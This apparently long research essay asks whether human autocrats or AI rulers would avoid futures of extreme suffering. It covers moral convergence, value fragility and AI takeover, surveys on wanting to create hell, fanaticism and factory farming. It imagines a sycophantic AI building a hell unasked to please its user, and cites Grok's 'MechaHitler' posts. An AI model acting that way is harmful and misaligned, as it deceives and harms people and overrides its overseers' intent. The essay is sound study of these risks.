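Forethought compares two people reflecting on morality to two people walking away from the same spot. This treats reflection as an at least partly random walk through possible moral views. In the simplest version, each step is one unit to the left or right with equal probability. After n steps, a walker is typically about √n units from the start, and two independent walkers are about √(2n) units apart. That is 14 units after 100 steps and about 1,400 after a million. In this model, the two people end up further apart the longer they reflect, even though neither has made a mistake.

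People agree today partly because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter can both support curing malaria. But with enough technology, the hedonist might want minds in uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the other might consider nearly worthless. Pressure to conform also brings people into agreement. In 1890, after a long US government campaign against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation that ended the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A ruler with lasting control of the world would face no such pressure.

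Superhuman advisers would correct factual errors and bad logic, which would remove some moral disagreement. But they would also let people take many more steps of reflection. According to Forethought, each person could run billions of simulated reflections, choose among advisers with different training and personalities, and rebuild his own mind. He could also tell the advisers never to question his favourite beliefs, as politicians tend to do with their advisers now.

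People's views drift randomly only if nothing pulls them in a particular direction. If the arguments for one view are much stronger than those for the others, people could end up close together however far apart they began. If people agree more about the worst outcomes than the best, their views could still drift in other directions, but something would turn them back whenever they approached the view that vast suffering is good or doesn't matter. A random walk alone gives no reason to expect such a barrier, which might come from a moral fact, shared human feelings or the strength of the arguments.

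### With moral facts and without them

For convergence to produce a mostly great future, most people with power would have to reach the correct view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to act on it. Forethought calls this *widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence*. The motivation has to be to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor because she believes it is best, but wouldn't change course if she learned that something else was better, doesn't have this motivation.

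Moral realists believe that there are facts about value which don't depend on what anyone thinks. If they are right, people with different starting points could all discover those facts by reflecting. But the truth may be very strange. Forethought compares persuading people of it to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. People might also avoid learning it, or accept it without acting on it. Growing richer may not help much. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away roughly $50 billion.

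Antirealists deny that there are such facts. On the simplest antirealist view, one future is better than another for me exactly when I prefer it. Accurate convergence would then mean everyone else coming to share my present preferences, and since everyone can say the same about their own, it can't happen for all of us. A more sophisticated antirealist appeals to what she would prefer after ideal reflection. That brings morality closer to what motivates her, but her reflection starts from her own intuitions and follows her own rules, so there is little reason to expect it to reach the same conclusions as someone else's. She could insist that there is one correct way to reflect, but that would bring back the kind of objectivity she doubted.

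Either way, Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence on the best future is unlikely. In a forum summary of the essay, MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at something like 5–10% of the value of the best feasible future. He hopes for partial convergence, with trade between people who hold different views, and he sets s-risks aside as "a big caveat".

The argument is weaker for the worst outcomes. If realism is true, the badness of agony may be among the easier moral facts to discover, and acting on it may demand less of a ruler than pursuing the best outcome. A ruler who would never devote the cosmos to some alien form of bliss might still accept a ban on torture. If antirealism is true, no moral fact would give rulers a reason to agree, but rulers with thousands of different ideals could still all dislike torture enough to leave it out of the futures they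 choose.

One contributor to *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a forum discussion, expects people to converge much more on whether slavery is bad than on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, and adds that individuals can settle matters of taste for themselves. The two hedonists' disagreement may be as hard to resolve by argument as one about ice cream, but if a ruler fills every galaxy with one kind of mind, nobody else can choose for themselves.

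### Carlsmith's human paperclippers

Fears about misaligned AI often rest on the idea that value is fragile. Carlsmith (2024) describes this in *Value fragility and AI takeover* as the claim that slightly different values lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. The usual example is an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. Two goals may lead to the same choices among familiar options, but a very powerful agent searches a much larger set. The best options in that set by one goal may be no better by the other than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little to anybody.

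Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* points out that this reasoning also applies between humans, unless something about humans prevents it. As they reflect, classical utilitarians might split into supporters of slightly different perfect pleasures, "hedonium-1" and "hedonium-2", and see each other much as we would see the paperclip-maker. Yudkowsky, who did most to spread the idea that value is fragile, thinks that replaying one perfect experience for ever would make the future worthless, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with it. Carlsmith also borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral theories to train lines that share a track through San Francisco and then end on opposite sides of the map.

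Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would rule much better than the paperclip-maker, and he traces a large part of the danger to letting any single agent become dictator. But the argument weakens one reason for preferring a human autocrat to an AI, because being human may not bring the autocrat's ideal future close to anyone else's.

Most of the futures used as examples in this debate don't require extreme suffering. They include endless repeated bliss, an empty universe, galaxies full of rats on heroin, and worshippers singing forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Many people would find these futures worthless or grotesque.

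### Avoiding the worst without agreeing about it

Two rulers might both avoid vast suffering without agreeing about anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 1,000 possible uses of the cosmos and 20 of them contain extreme suffering. The rulers' values are so different that each one's favourite use is an independent random draw from the 1,000. They have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a favourite. But each has a 98% chance of favouring a use without extreme suffering, so the chance that both do is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%.

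Both rulers avoided suffering because it was rare among the things they could have wanted. They may never have considered how bad it is, so we can't infer that they agree about it. If real goals are like this, a future without extreme suffering could come about even if minds don't agree more about the worst outcomes than about the best.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about a similar effect. It considers an AI whose values differ from human values on some share of all possible states of the world. The AI's values are catastrophic if pursuing them with unlimited power always leads to the states that humans consider worst. This requires the AI to undervalue every state that humans consider perfect and overvalue at least one of the worst. If P out of 1,000 possible states are perfect, catastrophic values are possible only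 if the AI can be wrong about at least P + 1 states.

If humans consider just one of 1,000 possible states perfect, errors on 0.2% of the states are enough to make an AI's values catastrophic. If someone cares only about avoiding extreme suffering, and so considers 980 of the states perfect and the other 20 bad to varying degrees, the AI would have to be wrong about 98.1% of them. This is only limited reassurance, because Cross and colleagues also show that if the possible states form a continuous range, catastrophic values can exist however small the permitted error.

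These results show what is possible, but not how likely it is. Treating a ruler's favourite as a random draw assumes that every use of the cosmos is equally likely to be the favourite. If we instead assume that simple goals are more likely than complicated ones, the probabilities depend on the language used to describe the goals, because that determines which goals count as simple. According to *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes.

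Even a 98% chance of avoiding the 20 isn't very reassuring. In the earlier comparison of Ruler A and Ruler B, a 2% chance of a future worth −20 was enough to make B worse than a ruler who achieved almost nothing. The risk is also higher with a ruler who likes variety. If the ruler divided the cosmos equally among 50 different uses chosen at random, the chance of including at least one of the 20 would be almost two in three. Less of the cosmos would then contain suffering, but a fiftieth of 20 billion galaxies is still 400 million.

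A mild dislike of suffering could greatly reduce the danger. Suppose a ruler would switch to its second favourite use if its favourite contained extreme suffering and the second didn't. It would then choose one of the 20 only if its top two were both among them, which has a probability of 20/1,000 × 19/999, or about 0.04%. This assumes the ruler likes its second choice nearly as much as its first. If the best use is far better than all the others, as *No Easy Eutopia* suggests, the ruler could lose most of the value it hoped for by switching, and a mild dislike might not be enough to make it switch.

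### Rulers who want suffering or have a use for it

The example no longer holds if a ruler's goals are connected with suffering. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a ruler wants others to suffer, out of sadism or because it thinks they deserve it, and so always picks one of the 20 uses that involve extreme suffering. Otherwise, its favourite is random as before. The total chance of extreme suffering rises from 2% to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9%, even though suffering is still just as rare among the possible uses.

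Suffering that is only a by-product can have a similar effect. A ruler might mainly want to predict its rivals, for example. Forty of the 1,000 uses would give it good predictions, and ten of those involve running minds in agony. If the ruler chose randomly among the forty, there would be a 25% chance of extreme suffering, even though it has no interest in pain. If the painful simulations were also the most accurate, the chance could approach 100%. We would learn much more about the danger from evidence about which goals require suffering than from the share of all possible goals that involve it.

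For agreement to help in these cases, the sadist would have to come to see suffering as bad, and the forecaster would have to care enough about it to accept worse predictions. An AI with random goals and no feelings about suffering might be safer than a human with strong feelings about who deserves to suffer, but more dangerous than a human who would give up a little of what he wants in order to prevent suffering.

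### Whose list of terrible futures?

Bads have free parameters too, so people may disagree about which 20 uses are terrible, though the example has so far assumed that they agree. One of the most important parameters is which beings can suffer. Forethought expects that digital minds could greatly outnumber biological ones. Their owners might treat them as ordinary software and, with help from biased AI advisers, persuade themselves that these minds are mere tools. People could also design digital minds never to complain.

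Suppose a ruler opposes extreme suffering but thinks that only minds much like human ones can feel it. It avoids the 20 uses on its list and chooses at random among the other 980. You think that simpler digital minds can suffer as well, so your list has 300 uses, including the same 20. The ruler will pick one of your other 280 about 29% of the time, even though you agree that extreme suffering is terrible and the ruler always acts on that belief.

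People could also disagree about what counts as extreme. One person might count a month of severe depression, while another counts only pain so intense that the victim can think of nothing else. If the less demanding standard adds 100 uses to the list, the chance that a random favourite is on it rises from 2% to 12%. People who agree that "extreme suffering" is bad might not notice this difference until somebody had to decide what to build.

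Some moral views would put futures on the list for reasons other than suffering. On *critical-level* views of population ethics, adding a life improves the world only if the life contains more than a certain amount of wellbeing. Someone who holds such a view could rank the first hedonist's ideal below extinction, because it consists of happy minds that last only a few seconds. Some environmentalists might see the settlement of other star systems as a catastrophe in itself.

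Even people with identical lists might accept different risks. Take two people who both think the same dystopia is terrible, but value it at −1 and −99. One plan guarantees a future worth 0.1. Another has a 99% chance of a future worth 0.3 and a 1% chance of the dystopia. The first person values the risky plan at 0.297 − 0.01, or about 0.29, and prefers it. The second values it at 0.297 − 0.99, or about −0.69, which is worse than extinction at 0. More agreement that the dystopia is bad wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because they already agree on that.

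### Three scenarios

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three possibilities for what would happen if everyone could reflect under good conditions:

- *No convergence*: beings with different preferences almost never reach the correct view and act on it.
- *Humans only*: humans generally converge with one another, but aliens and AIs generally don't converge with them.
- *Broad convergence*: a fairly high share of humans, aliens and AIs converge.

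Many people hold the humans-only view, which most favours a human autocrat over an AI. Forethought thinks it less likely than the other two. If the best future is a very narrow target, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it. Something in the world itself, such as the strength of the arguments, would have to lead people there, and it would probably lead AIs there too.

That objection is much weaker for the worst outcomes. Many different outcomes avoid extreme suffering, so human preferences could be precise enough to avoid it even if they are far too imprecise to pick out the best experience. Humans could then agree about which outcomes are worst but not about which are best. In that case, a human autocrat would have little advantage over an AI in creating positive value, but might be less likely to cause an s-risk. How much less likely would depend on how often an AI's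 goals lead to suffering, and on whether the autocrat shares the common aversion to it.

If there were no convergence on the best future, nearly every ruler's ideal would be worth close to nothing to everybody else, so the comparison of worst outcomes would matter more. If AIs and humans both agreed more about the worst outcomes than the best, that would help keep both from causing vast suffering, and AI rule and human autocracy would differ less. Some people would need little more than that to be satisfied. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who would think the outcome was great as long as his own corner of the universe went as he wished and the rest avoided anything morally repugnant, even if almost none of the rest matched his idea of the best future.

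Forethought argues that people should mostly act as if broad convergence were true, partly because they can achieve more if it is. Suppose someone has a billionth of all power, and that without convergence the world is heading for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if she controlled everything. She could raise that to about a millionth by becoming a hundred times as powerful. If there is broad convergence, she could probably gain more than a millionth by making human survival or a good future slightly more likely.

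But this calculation leaves out futures worse than extinction. In a world with no convergence, reducing the chance of a future worth −20 by one in a million would gain her 20 millionths, about twenty times as much as pursuing power would. And if the asymmetry of agreement holds, even people who share none of her other goals would have a reason to help her.

If minds broadly converge, a human autocrat and an AI might end up with much the same values, so an asymmetry between agreement on the worst and the best outcomes would matter mainly before their values converged. A ruler could start settling galaxies long before it finished thinking. It might come to oppose agony after a year of reflection but take a million years to identify the best experience. It could then still waste most of the cosmos on the wrong kind of bliss, but it would have had time to rule out torture before the first ships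 left.

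## Believers who would create hell

Some people believe that certain others deserve the worst suffering imaginable. They agree that hell would be agony, and they think it suits the wicked for that reason. This is an extreme form of *retributivism*, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is therefore good or just. It is a harder case for the asymmetry of agreement than ordinary cruelty, because a retributivist is trying to do right, while a cruel person may know he is doing wrong. A commenter on the forum post *Managing risks while trying to do good* treats the idea that heretics deserve eternal torture as a sincere moral view that has been common in many times and places.

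### Asking people whether to create hell

In a pilot survey by David Althaus, who researches risks of extreme suffering, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that, if hell didn't exist, "we should create hell in order to punish all the sinners". Althaus mentioned the result in passing and gave no sample size, so it was mainly a reason to run a bigger study.

Althaus, Harris and colleagues (2026) have since done so in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries and kept the answers of 1,084. They dropped people who failed attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly, or contradicted themselves badly, for example by answering that 80% of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and 60% deserves unbearable pain forever.

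Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a seven-point scale. Many who agreed with a statement gave inconsistent answers to other questions, so the researchers focused on those who also chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and who said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. The table gives the ranges across countries.

| Statement | Agreed: US and UK | Agreed: China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Met the stricter test: US, UK, Pakistan | Met the stricter test: China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
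|---|---|---|---|---|
| If hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever | 18–20% | 51–57% | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 13–18% | 39–53% | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 15% | 35–52% | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Careless clicking can't easily explain all of this. "Forever" was the last of 11 options, so someone answering at random would meet the stricter test only about 4% of the time (3/7 × 1/11, since almost any position on the percentage slider is at least 1%). But the data from some countries are poor. In Pakistan, only 13% of the sample passed the checks. Of those, 51% wanted to create hell, 25% also chose "forever", and 10.5% also thought that at least 1% of people deserved it. The differences between countries may therefore partly reflect translation and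 how carefully people read the questions.

Althaus and colleagues also worry that hurried respondents took the statement about hell as a chance to express strong disapproval of evil people. Others may have wanted hell as a deterrent, which isn't retributivism, since someone who wants only to deter crime would prefer that the threat worked and hell stayed empty. The survey makes it fairly likely that a noticeable minority in several countries endorses eternal torment when asked, but it doesn't measure how many would inflict it if they could.

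### Believing in hell and approving of it

Belief in hell is much more common than the wish to create one. According to Pew Research Center's *Belief in Hell*, 58% of the 35,071 American adults surveyed in 2014 believed in hell, compared with 59% in 2007. The figure was 82% among evangelical Protestants, 63% among Catholics and 7% among Jehovah's Witnesses. But these people said only that hell exists, and someone can believe that while hoping nobody goes there.

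Many believers also hold gentler views of hell than the survey's wording suggests. Christianity Today (2021) reported that a quarter of American evangelicals, and most mainline Protestants and Catholics, believe followers of other religions can reach heaven. The European Academy of Religion and Society's *Fire and brimstone* explains that Catholic teaching describes hell as "definitive self-exclusion" from God, so the damned choose it. A Catholic who accepts this may regard each person's damnation as a tragedy.

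People who believe in hell also don't seem to get much joy from it. *Going through hell* (Dolan, 2014) describes research by the psychologists Azim Shariff and Lara Aknin, who found that these believers tend to be less happy and less satisfied with their lives. That doesn't show how they feel about the damned, but it would be a little surprising if most of them enjoyed the thought of people being tormented forever.

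People can also want to create hell without believing in it. Most people in the British and Chinese samples were atheists or agnostics, yet at least 11% of the British and 19% of the Chinese participants met the stricter test for wanting to create hell. Counting believers is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people might want a ruler to create it.

### Bad but deserved, good, or good forever

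People who say that a murderer deserves to suffer can mean different things. Suppose the murder makes the world worse by 10 units, and the murderer's pain, considered on its own, makes it worse by another 3. Someone who thinks suffering is bad even when it is deserved puts the total at −13. She may still support prison because it protects the public or because she thinks justice requires it regardless of the consequences.

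Another person thinks that deserved suffering is good. For him, the punishment might add 5 units, bringing the total to −5. He wants the murderer to suffer, but −5 is still worse than nothing, so he would much rather the murder had never happened and has no reason to create murderers in order to punish them. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held roughly this view. He wrote that a people about to leave their island and scatter across the world should first execute the last murderer in prison, although nobody would remain to be deterred. But Kant also thought the execution must not involve degrading cruelty.

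A third person thinks that eternal suffering is good. If each century of the murderer's torment adds 5 units, it offsets the murder after two centuries, and the world then keeps getting better. On this view, a world with a murder and a hell is eventually better than a world with neither. Most believers in hell would presumably reject that conclusion, and they could say that punishment only makes up for part of the wrong, or that its value levels off. But then it is less clear why the punishment must go on forever.

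Some famous theologians came close to saying that hell makes heaven better. Thomas Aquinas wrote in the thirteenth century that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked", which God allows them to see perfectly. He added that they rejoice in God's justice and their own escape, not directly in the pain, so he need not have thought that pain is good in itself. The eighteenth-century American preacher Jonathan Edwards said that the sight of hell's torments would "exalt the happiness of the saints forever". His follower Samuel Hopkins thought that if the fire ever went out, the light of heaven would dim and much of the happiness there would end.

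The Quran describes God replacing the skin of the damned whenever it burns away, so that they keep feeling the punishment. Althaus and colleagues quote this verse alongside Aquinas, but stress that both Christianity and Islam reserve judgement for God. They know of no serious theologian who has proposed that humans build a hell, and most theologians would probably call the idea blasphemous. Many Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone, or that the souls of the wicked cease to exist. The danger would come from someone who misread these traditions or used them to excuse a wish to hurt people.

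Secular ideologies have their own versions of damnation, for traitors and counter-revolutionaries instead of sinners. The Nazi camps, Stalin's Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's Tuol Sleng prison all tortured people more than seemed necessary to frighten others or extract information, which suggests to Althaus and colleagues that punishment for its own sake was part of the motive.

These people can all accept that agony is terrible for the person in it, and everyone probably still agrees about *undeserved* agony. But that agreement protects only people whom the ruler considers innocent. In the survey, more than half of the participants thought that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever, and a quarter put the figure at 7% or higher. Most participants failed the stricter test, so there may still be far more agreement against hell than about the best possible future. The asymmetry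 of agreement can therefore still hold as a claim about most people, but it is less reassuring if one person will rule, because he could come from the minority.

### Why fanatics might keep the wish

Althaus thinks that the people who most want to punish their enemies are also among the least likely to change their minds. He and his colleagues define *ideological fanaticism* as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. They judge that it was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. In their survey, wanting to create hell correlated modestly (0.26 to 0.37) with several signs of fanaticism, such as believing that some people, texts or traditions are always right and that nobody should doubt them. Its correlation with sadism was 0.25.

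Fanatical ideologies forbid doubt. If questioning the holy book or the leader is a sin, a believer can't begin the kind of reflection that might change his values. Gollwitzer, Olcaysoy Okten and colleagues (2022), in *Discordant knowing*, studied a related state of mind, in which people feel certain of something while thinking that most others disagree. They found more of it among anti-vaccine fanatics and members of a fanatical religious group than among other people. Their experiments on the US presidential election and the morality of abortion also suggested that this state of mind makes people more fanatical. Victory might soften a ruler who had silenced all opposition, because he might no longer feel surrounded by people who disagree, but it would also leave nobody to tell him he was wrong.

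Extrapolating a fanatic's values may not solve this problem. On some accounts, extrapolation also makes a person more like the one he wishes he were. A humble person may wish to be wiser and kinder, but a fanatic may wish to be more devout and less troubled by pity, so making him more like his ideal self would make him worse. Althaus and colleagues imagine the leader of a theocracy who gets superintelligent AI in 2040 after a lifetime of ordering torture and executions. To correct his beliefs, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that cared about his feelings might leave his beliefs alone.

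Fanatics can also place positive value on harm, which makes their certainty much more dangerous. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a commenter asked why fanatics should worry us more than people who want to preserve nature, given how much wild animals suffer. Althaus replied that nature lovers don't want the suffering. If advanced technology could keep the forests and remove the pain, many of them might agree to it, especially in exchange for resources. No such bargain is possible with someone who thinks torment is morally desirable, because removing the pain would remove what he wants.

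Althaus made a similar contrast in the LessWrong discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* when someone brought up Genghis Khan. A pure conqueror wants an empire and may kill millions to get it, but he has no obvious reason to torture anyone forever once he has won. Althaus thinks such a conqueror would also be more open to reflection and compromise than a fanatic.

But Althaus and colleagues say that many fanatics are capable of reform. They cite an experiment in which conversations with the AI model GPT-4 lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories, even among strong believers. They also suggest that a fanatic might agree to an honest inquiry if someone told him that, since he is right, more knowledge can only prove it. However, a conspiracy theory is usually much less central to someone's life than a religion, and a ruler could end the conversation whenever he liked.

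### What if he learned there was no God?

The wish for hell often comes with beliefs about the world that could be false. Oliver Habryka's April 2026 essay *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* prompted an argument about whether people would still want hell without those beliefs. Habryka expects that very few people with healthy minds would choose to keep false beliefs that matter to the future, because true beliefs are so useful and people know it. A zealot who wants sinners in hell because he believes God does should stop wanting it once he stops believing in God. Still wanting it while knowing everything about the world would take extraordinary commitment.

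One commenter replied that the wish for hell may no longer depend on the religious belief that produced it. A child might learn that sinners belong in hell because God says so, and grow up thinking that a just world includes a hell. By then he may want hell for its own sake, so he would still want it after learning that there is no God to run it. Another commenter thought the problem could be even worse, because a person with a superintelligent AI at his command would in effect become a god, and if he had always believed that a god may send people to hell, he could then do so himself.

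The survey gives the second side some support. Participants had to suppose that hell didn't exist, and many atheists and agnostics still seem to have wanted one. But participants didn't have to imagine losing their faith, and someone who answers an online question in ten seconds hasn't had time to reflect. A better test would give people who met the stricter criteria some good arguments against eternal punishment, let them discuss the arguments for several weeks, and ask them again a year later.

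People who stop believing in God might give up the wish for eternal punishment more easily than the wish to punish. Edwards and others defended endless punishment by arguing that a sin against an infinitely great God is infinitely bad. Without God, that argument fails, and anyone who still wants endless punishment has to explain why seventy years of wrongdoing deserve a trillion years of agony. Someone who cared about proportion might want a long sentence instead.

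Beliefs about free will may matter too. *Free Will Belief Predicts Individual and Societal Punitiveness Across 44 Countries* reports a survey of 8,917 people in which those who believed more strongly in free will were more punitive towards everyday wrongdoing. Countries where the belief was stronger also had more support for the death penalty and higher imprisonment rates. If people want to punish because they think wrongdoers could have done otherwise, a ruler who came to doubt this might become more merciful. But the survey can't show whether the belief or the wish to punish comes first, and people who already want to punish someone have a motive to believe he acted freely.

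The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky doesn't think anyone has free will, but in his book *Behave* he describes a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler. He is firm that he would never want to act on it. His science hasn't removed the urge, but it has given him a reason to reject it. Another person could have the same urge, learn the same science, and decide to trust the urge.

A believer might also use AI to make his beliefs true. Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently acted partly to bring about what he thought the Torah predicted. Althaus and colleagues also cite reports that Iranian officials arranged the rape of women prisoners before their execution, to keep them out of paradise. People who do such things don't leave damnation to God. With enough power, a believer who discovered that there was no hell could build one to make his scripture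 accurate. Althaus and colleagues imagine that a sycophantic AI might do this without being told, because its user expected to be able to see the damned from paradise.

Better information would probably weaken the wish to create hell in many people, especially those who want hell only because they think God does. Nobody knows how many would still want it, but a small share could matter. Suppose, unrealistically, that a human autocrat were a random member of the public, that 12% of the public wanted to create hell, and that one in ten of those would still want to after reflection and would do it. The chance of a hell would be 1.2%, just under the roughly 1.4% at which Ruler B, from the earlier comparison, became worse than a ruler who achieves almost nothing. If 22% wanted to create hell, the chance would be 2.2%, well above that threshold.

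### How much punishment would be enough?

Even if the list of victims were fixed, endless punishment could produce suffering on an astronomical scale. One per cent of today's population is about 82 million people. Something like 117 billion humans have ever been born, and at a generous average of 40 years each, they have lived fewer than 5 trillion years in total. The 82 million would together spend more years than that in agony in less than 60,000 years. If the ruler ran them as digital minds at a thousand times normal speed, it would take less than 60 years.

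A ruler with a *scope-sensitive preference* would go further, because he would keep wanting more as his resources grew. What he would want more of depends on his values. If he wants wrongdoers to get only what they deserve, extra galaxies are no use to him once he has punished them all. If he thinks more torment is always better, he could use the galaxies to make it more intense or to copy the people he hates. He would create new sinners only if he thought a sinner in hell was better than no sinner at all. Habryka doubts that hatred often grows in this way. Somebody who hates Bob may want him to suffer forever, but would need very unusual beliefs to want a trillion copies of Bob to suffer.

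Althaus is more worried, because he expects moral wishes to grow with resources more than selfish ones do. A selfish man might be satisfied with a galaxy or two, while someone who wants to purify the universe would want to reach all of it. Althaus and colleagues also describe *purity spirals*, in which members of a movement compete to show their loyalty by demanding ever harsher penalties, and anyone who proposes only execution looks like a traitor. The list of enemies can grow in the same way, so a movement that had defeated all its opponents might keep finding new ones among its members. This is speculative, as they admit, but it could happen without anyone wanting more sinners, if people kept broadening the definition of one.

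Even if fanatics permanently controlled only 1% of the galaxies within reach, they would have 200 million galaxies in which to carry out their ideas of justice.

### Could an AI learn that people deserve hell?

An AI that cared only about making paperclips would have no concept of guilt, and so no reason to see punishment as an end in itself. But an AI trained on human writing learns from sermons on damnation, revenge tragedies and millions of angry comments about what should happen to criminals, as well as from people who forgive their enemies and campaign against torture. It could describe all these attitudes without adopting any of them.

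Later training could still push it towards one of them. Developers often use people's ratings to teach an AI which answers are better, and raters who prefer harsh answers could make it more punitive. Althaus and colleagues suggest screening raters for undesirable traits, and rewarding compassion and humility. They also point to Grok, an AI model from xAI, which produced antisemitic posts in July 2025 and called itself "MechaHitler". That episode shows that a released model can express fanatical hatred, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could hold a lasting wish to see people suffer. A fanatical government could also deliberately train an AI to follow its holy book or manifesto, and that AI might be as punitive as its makers.

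This complicates the hope that an AI would oppose suffering because it had learned human moral concerns from its training. Those concerns include compassion, but also the belief that wicked people should be punished for what they did. An AI with a strong sense of justice might treat innocent people far better than the paperclip-maker would, but guilty people far worse, and it might decide that its opponents were guilty.

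Althaus and colleagues would rather give AI systems good principles for judging the worst human writing than hide it from them, partly because an AI that understands a hateful ideology can argue against it better. They also propose that a future constitution governing space include a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. An AI could obey this ban without having any opinion about what wrongdoers deserve. A human retributivist could also obey it if, like Kant, they think there are limits to what anyone may do to a murderer.

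## Factory farming: suffering that people condemn and still pay for

A ban on deliberately inflicting extreme suffering might leave factory farms untouched, because the animals' pain is a by-product of producing meat cheaply, not something farmers want. A chicken that grew just as fast on the same feed and felt nothing would suit them as well, or better, since lame and sick birds cost money. Hardly anyone thinks a chicken deserves to suffer, so the disagreement about deserved suffering that makes hell a hard case mostly doesn't arise. Factory farming is a better test of whether people who agree that something is bad will stop paying for it.

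### How many animals, and how they live

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to the United Nations data in Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*. That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most of the animals were chickens, and the 4.2 billion ducks outnumbered sheep, pigs and cows combined. The number of fish is much less certain because the UN records them by weight. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 124 billion farmed fish were killed in 2019, with a range of 78 to 171 billion, about nine times as many as in 1990. The research group Rethink Priorities forecasts that farmers will slaughter roughly 270% more animals within ten years, a midpoint estimate that includes farmed insects.

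Not all of these animals live on factory farms, a term with no agreed definition. US officials apply it to operations that confine large numbers of animals for at least 45 days a year. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) reports that 99% of American livestock were factory-farmed by that standard in 2022. It also estimates that 74% of farmed land animals worldwide, or about 23 billion at any one time, live on factory farms, but the data behind this estimate are much poorer.

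The best evidence on conditions concerns broilers, which are chickens raised for meat. Nielsen, Alvarez and colleagues (2023) reviewed their welfare for the European Food Safety Authority in *Welfare of broilers on farm*. The EU raises around 6 billion broilers a year, most of them indoors and tightly packed, and slaughters them at 28 to 42 days old. The review lists ten serious welfare problems, including heat stress, skin damage, poor rest and trouble walking. Fast growth causes much of the lameness, which can make it hard for a bird to reach food and water. The parent birds also tend to grow too fast, so farmers restrict their feed, which leaves the birds hungry for long periods.

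The review's experts judged that the birds' feet, walking and natural behaviour start to suffer when a barn holds more than 11 kilograms of chicken per square metre. Faunalytics' *Chicken Welfare Versus Emissions* gives a typical figure of 36 kilograms for Sweden, which has fairly strong animal welfare laws, and reports that other European countries are similar. If each bird weighs 2.5 kilograms at slaughter, that is more than 14 birds per square metre, each with slightly more floor space than a sheet of A4 paper.

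Forethought thinks the suffering that animal farming causes may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries. Whether it does depends on how much a chicken can feel and how much its feelings count, but so many animals are farmed that the total suffering is large even if we give each animal's suffering much less weight.

### Why people buy what they would vote to forbid

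In 2018, almost 63% of Californian voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale of eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in less than a minimum amount of space. Many of those voters had presumably been buying such products the week before. They may not have known what they were buying, may not give animals full moral weight, may care more about the price, or may have seen no point in acting alone. Ignorance and price would not explain the same behaviour in a rich and well-informed ruler, but such a ruler might still not give animals full moral weight.

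Many consumers don't know how the animals they eat were raised. Sentience Institute's *99% of US farmed animals live on factory farms, study shows* (2019) reports the think tank's 2017 poll, in which 75% of American adults believed that they usually bought humane products. Only about 1% of the country's farmed animals live outside factory farms, so most of those adults must be wrong. In Britain, researchers interviewed 30 people familiar with the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of welfare standards that companies can adopt. Royal Veterinary College's *New research from the RVC reveals differing views* identifies a mismatch between what consumers buy and what they understand as a key reason why few British chickens live under those standards.

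But people who like cheap chicken have a reason not to find out how the chickens lived, and the poll can't distinguish people who were misled from people who would rather not know. A ruler with superhuman advisers could learn how broiler chickens live in an afternoon, but he would have to choose to ask.

Information about animal suffering is less likely to change the mind of someone who cares very little about animals. In *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that the police would arrest you for treating a dog the way farmers treat chickens. People who accept this difference may understand how much chickens suffer and just care more about dogs. Becoming rich or learning more biology wouldn't necessarily change that, so a ruler could keep the same attitude for as long as he ruled.

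Treating chickens better would cost buyers little. According to the news site Sentient Media, a 2025 commentary in the journal *Nature Food* estimated that switching to slower-growing breeds would prevent 15 to 100 hours of suffering per bird and add about $1 per kilogram to the price of meat. The Stockholm Environment Institute, which took part in the research, puts the reduction in intense pain at 33 hours or more. If a bird yields 1.75 kilograms of meat, buyers could prevent an hour of suffering for 2 to 12 cents. A person who eats 30 kilograms of chicken a year would pay about $30 more.

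Many people in rich countries could afford that. If they know about it and still refuse, they either care very little about chickens or doubt their money would help. A ruler who owned the world wouldn't notice $30 per person, so he would escape this problem almost completely, at least for chicken.

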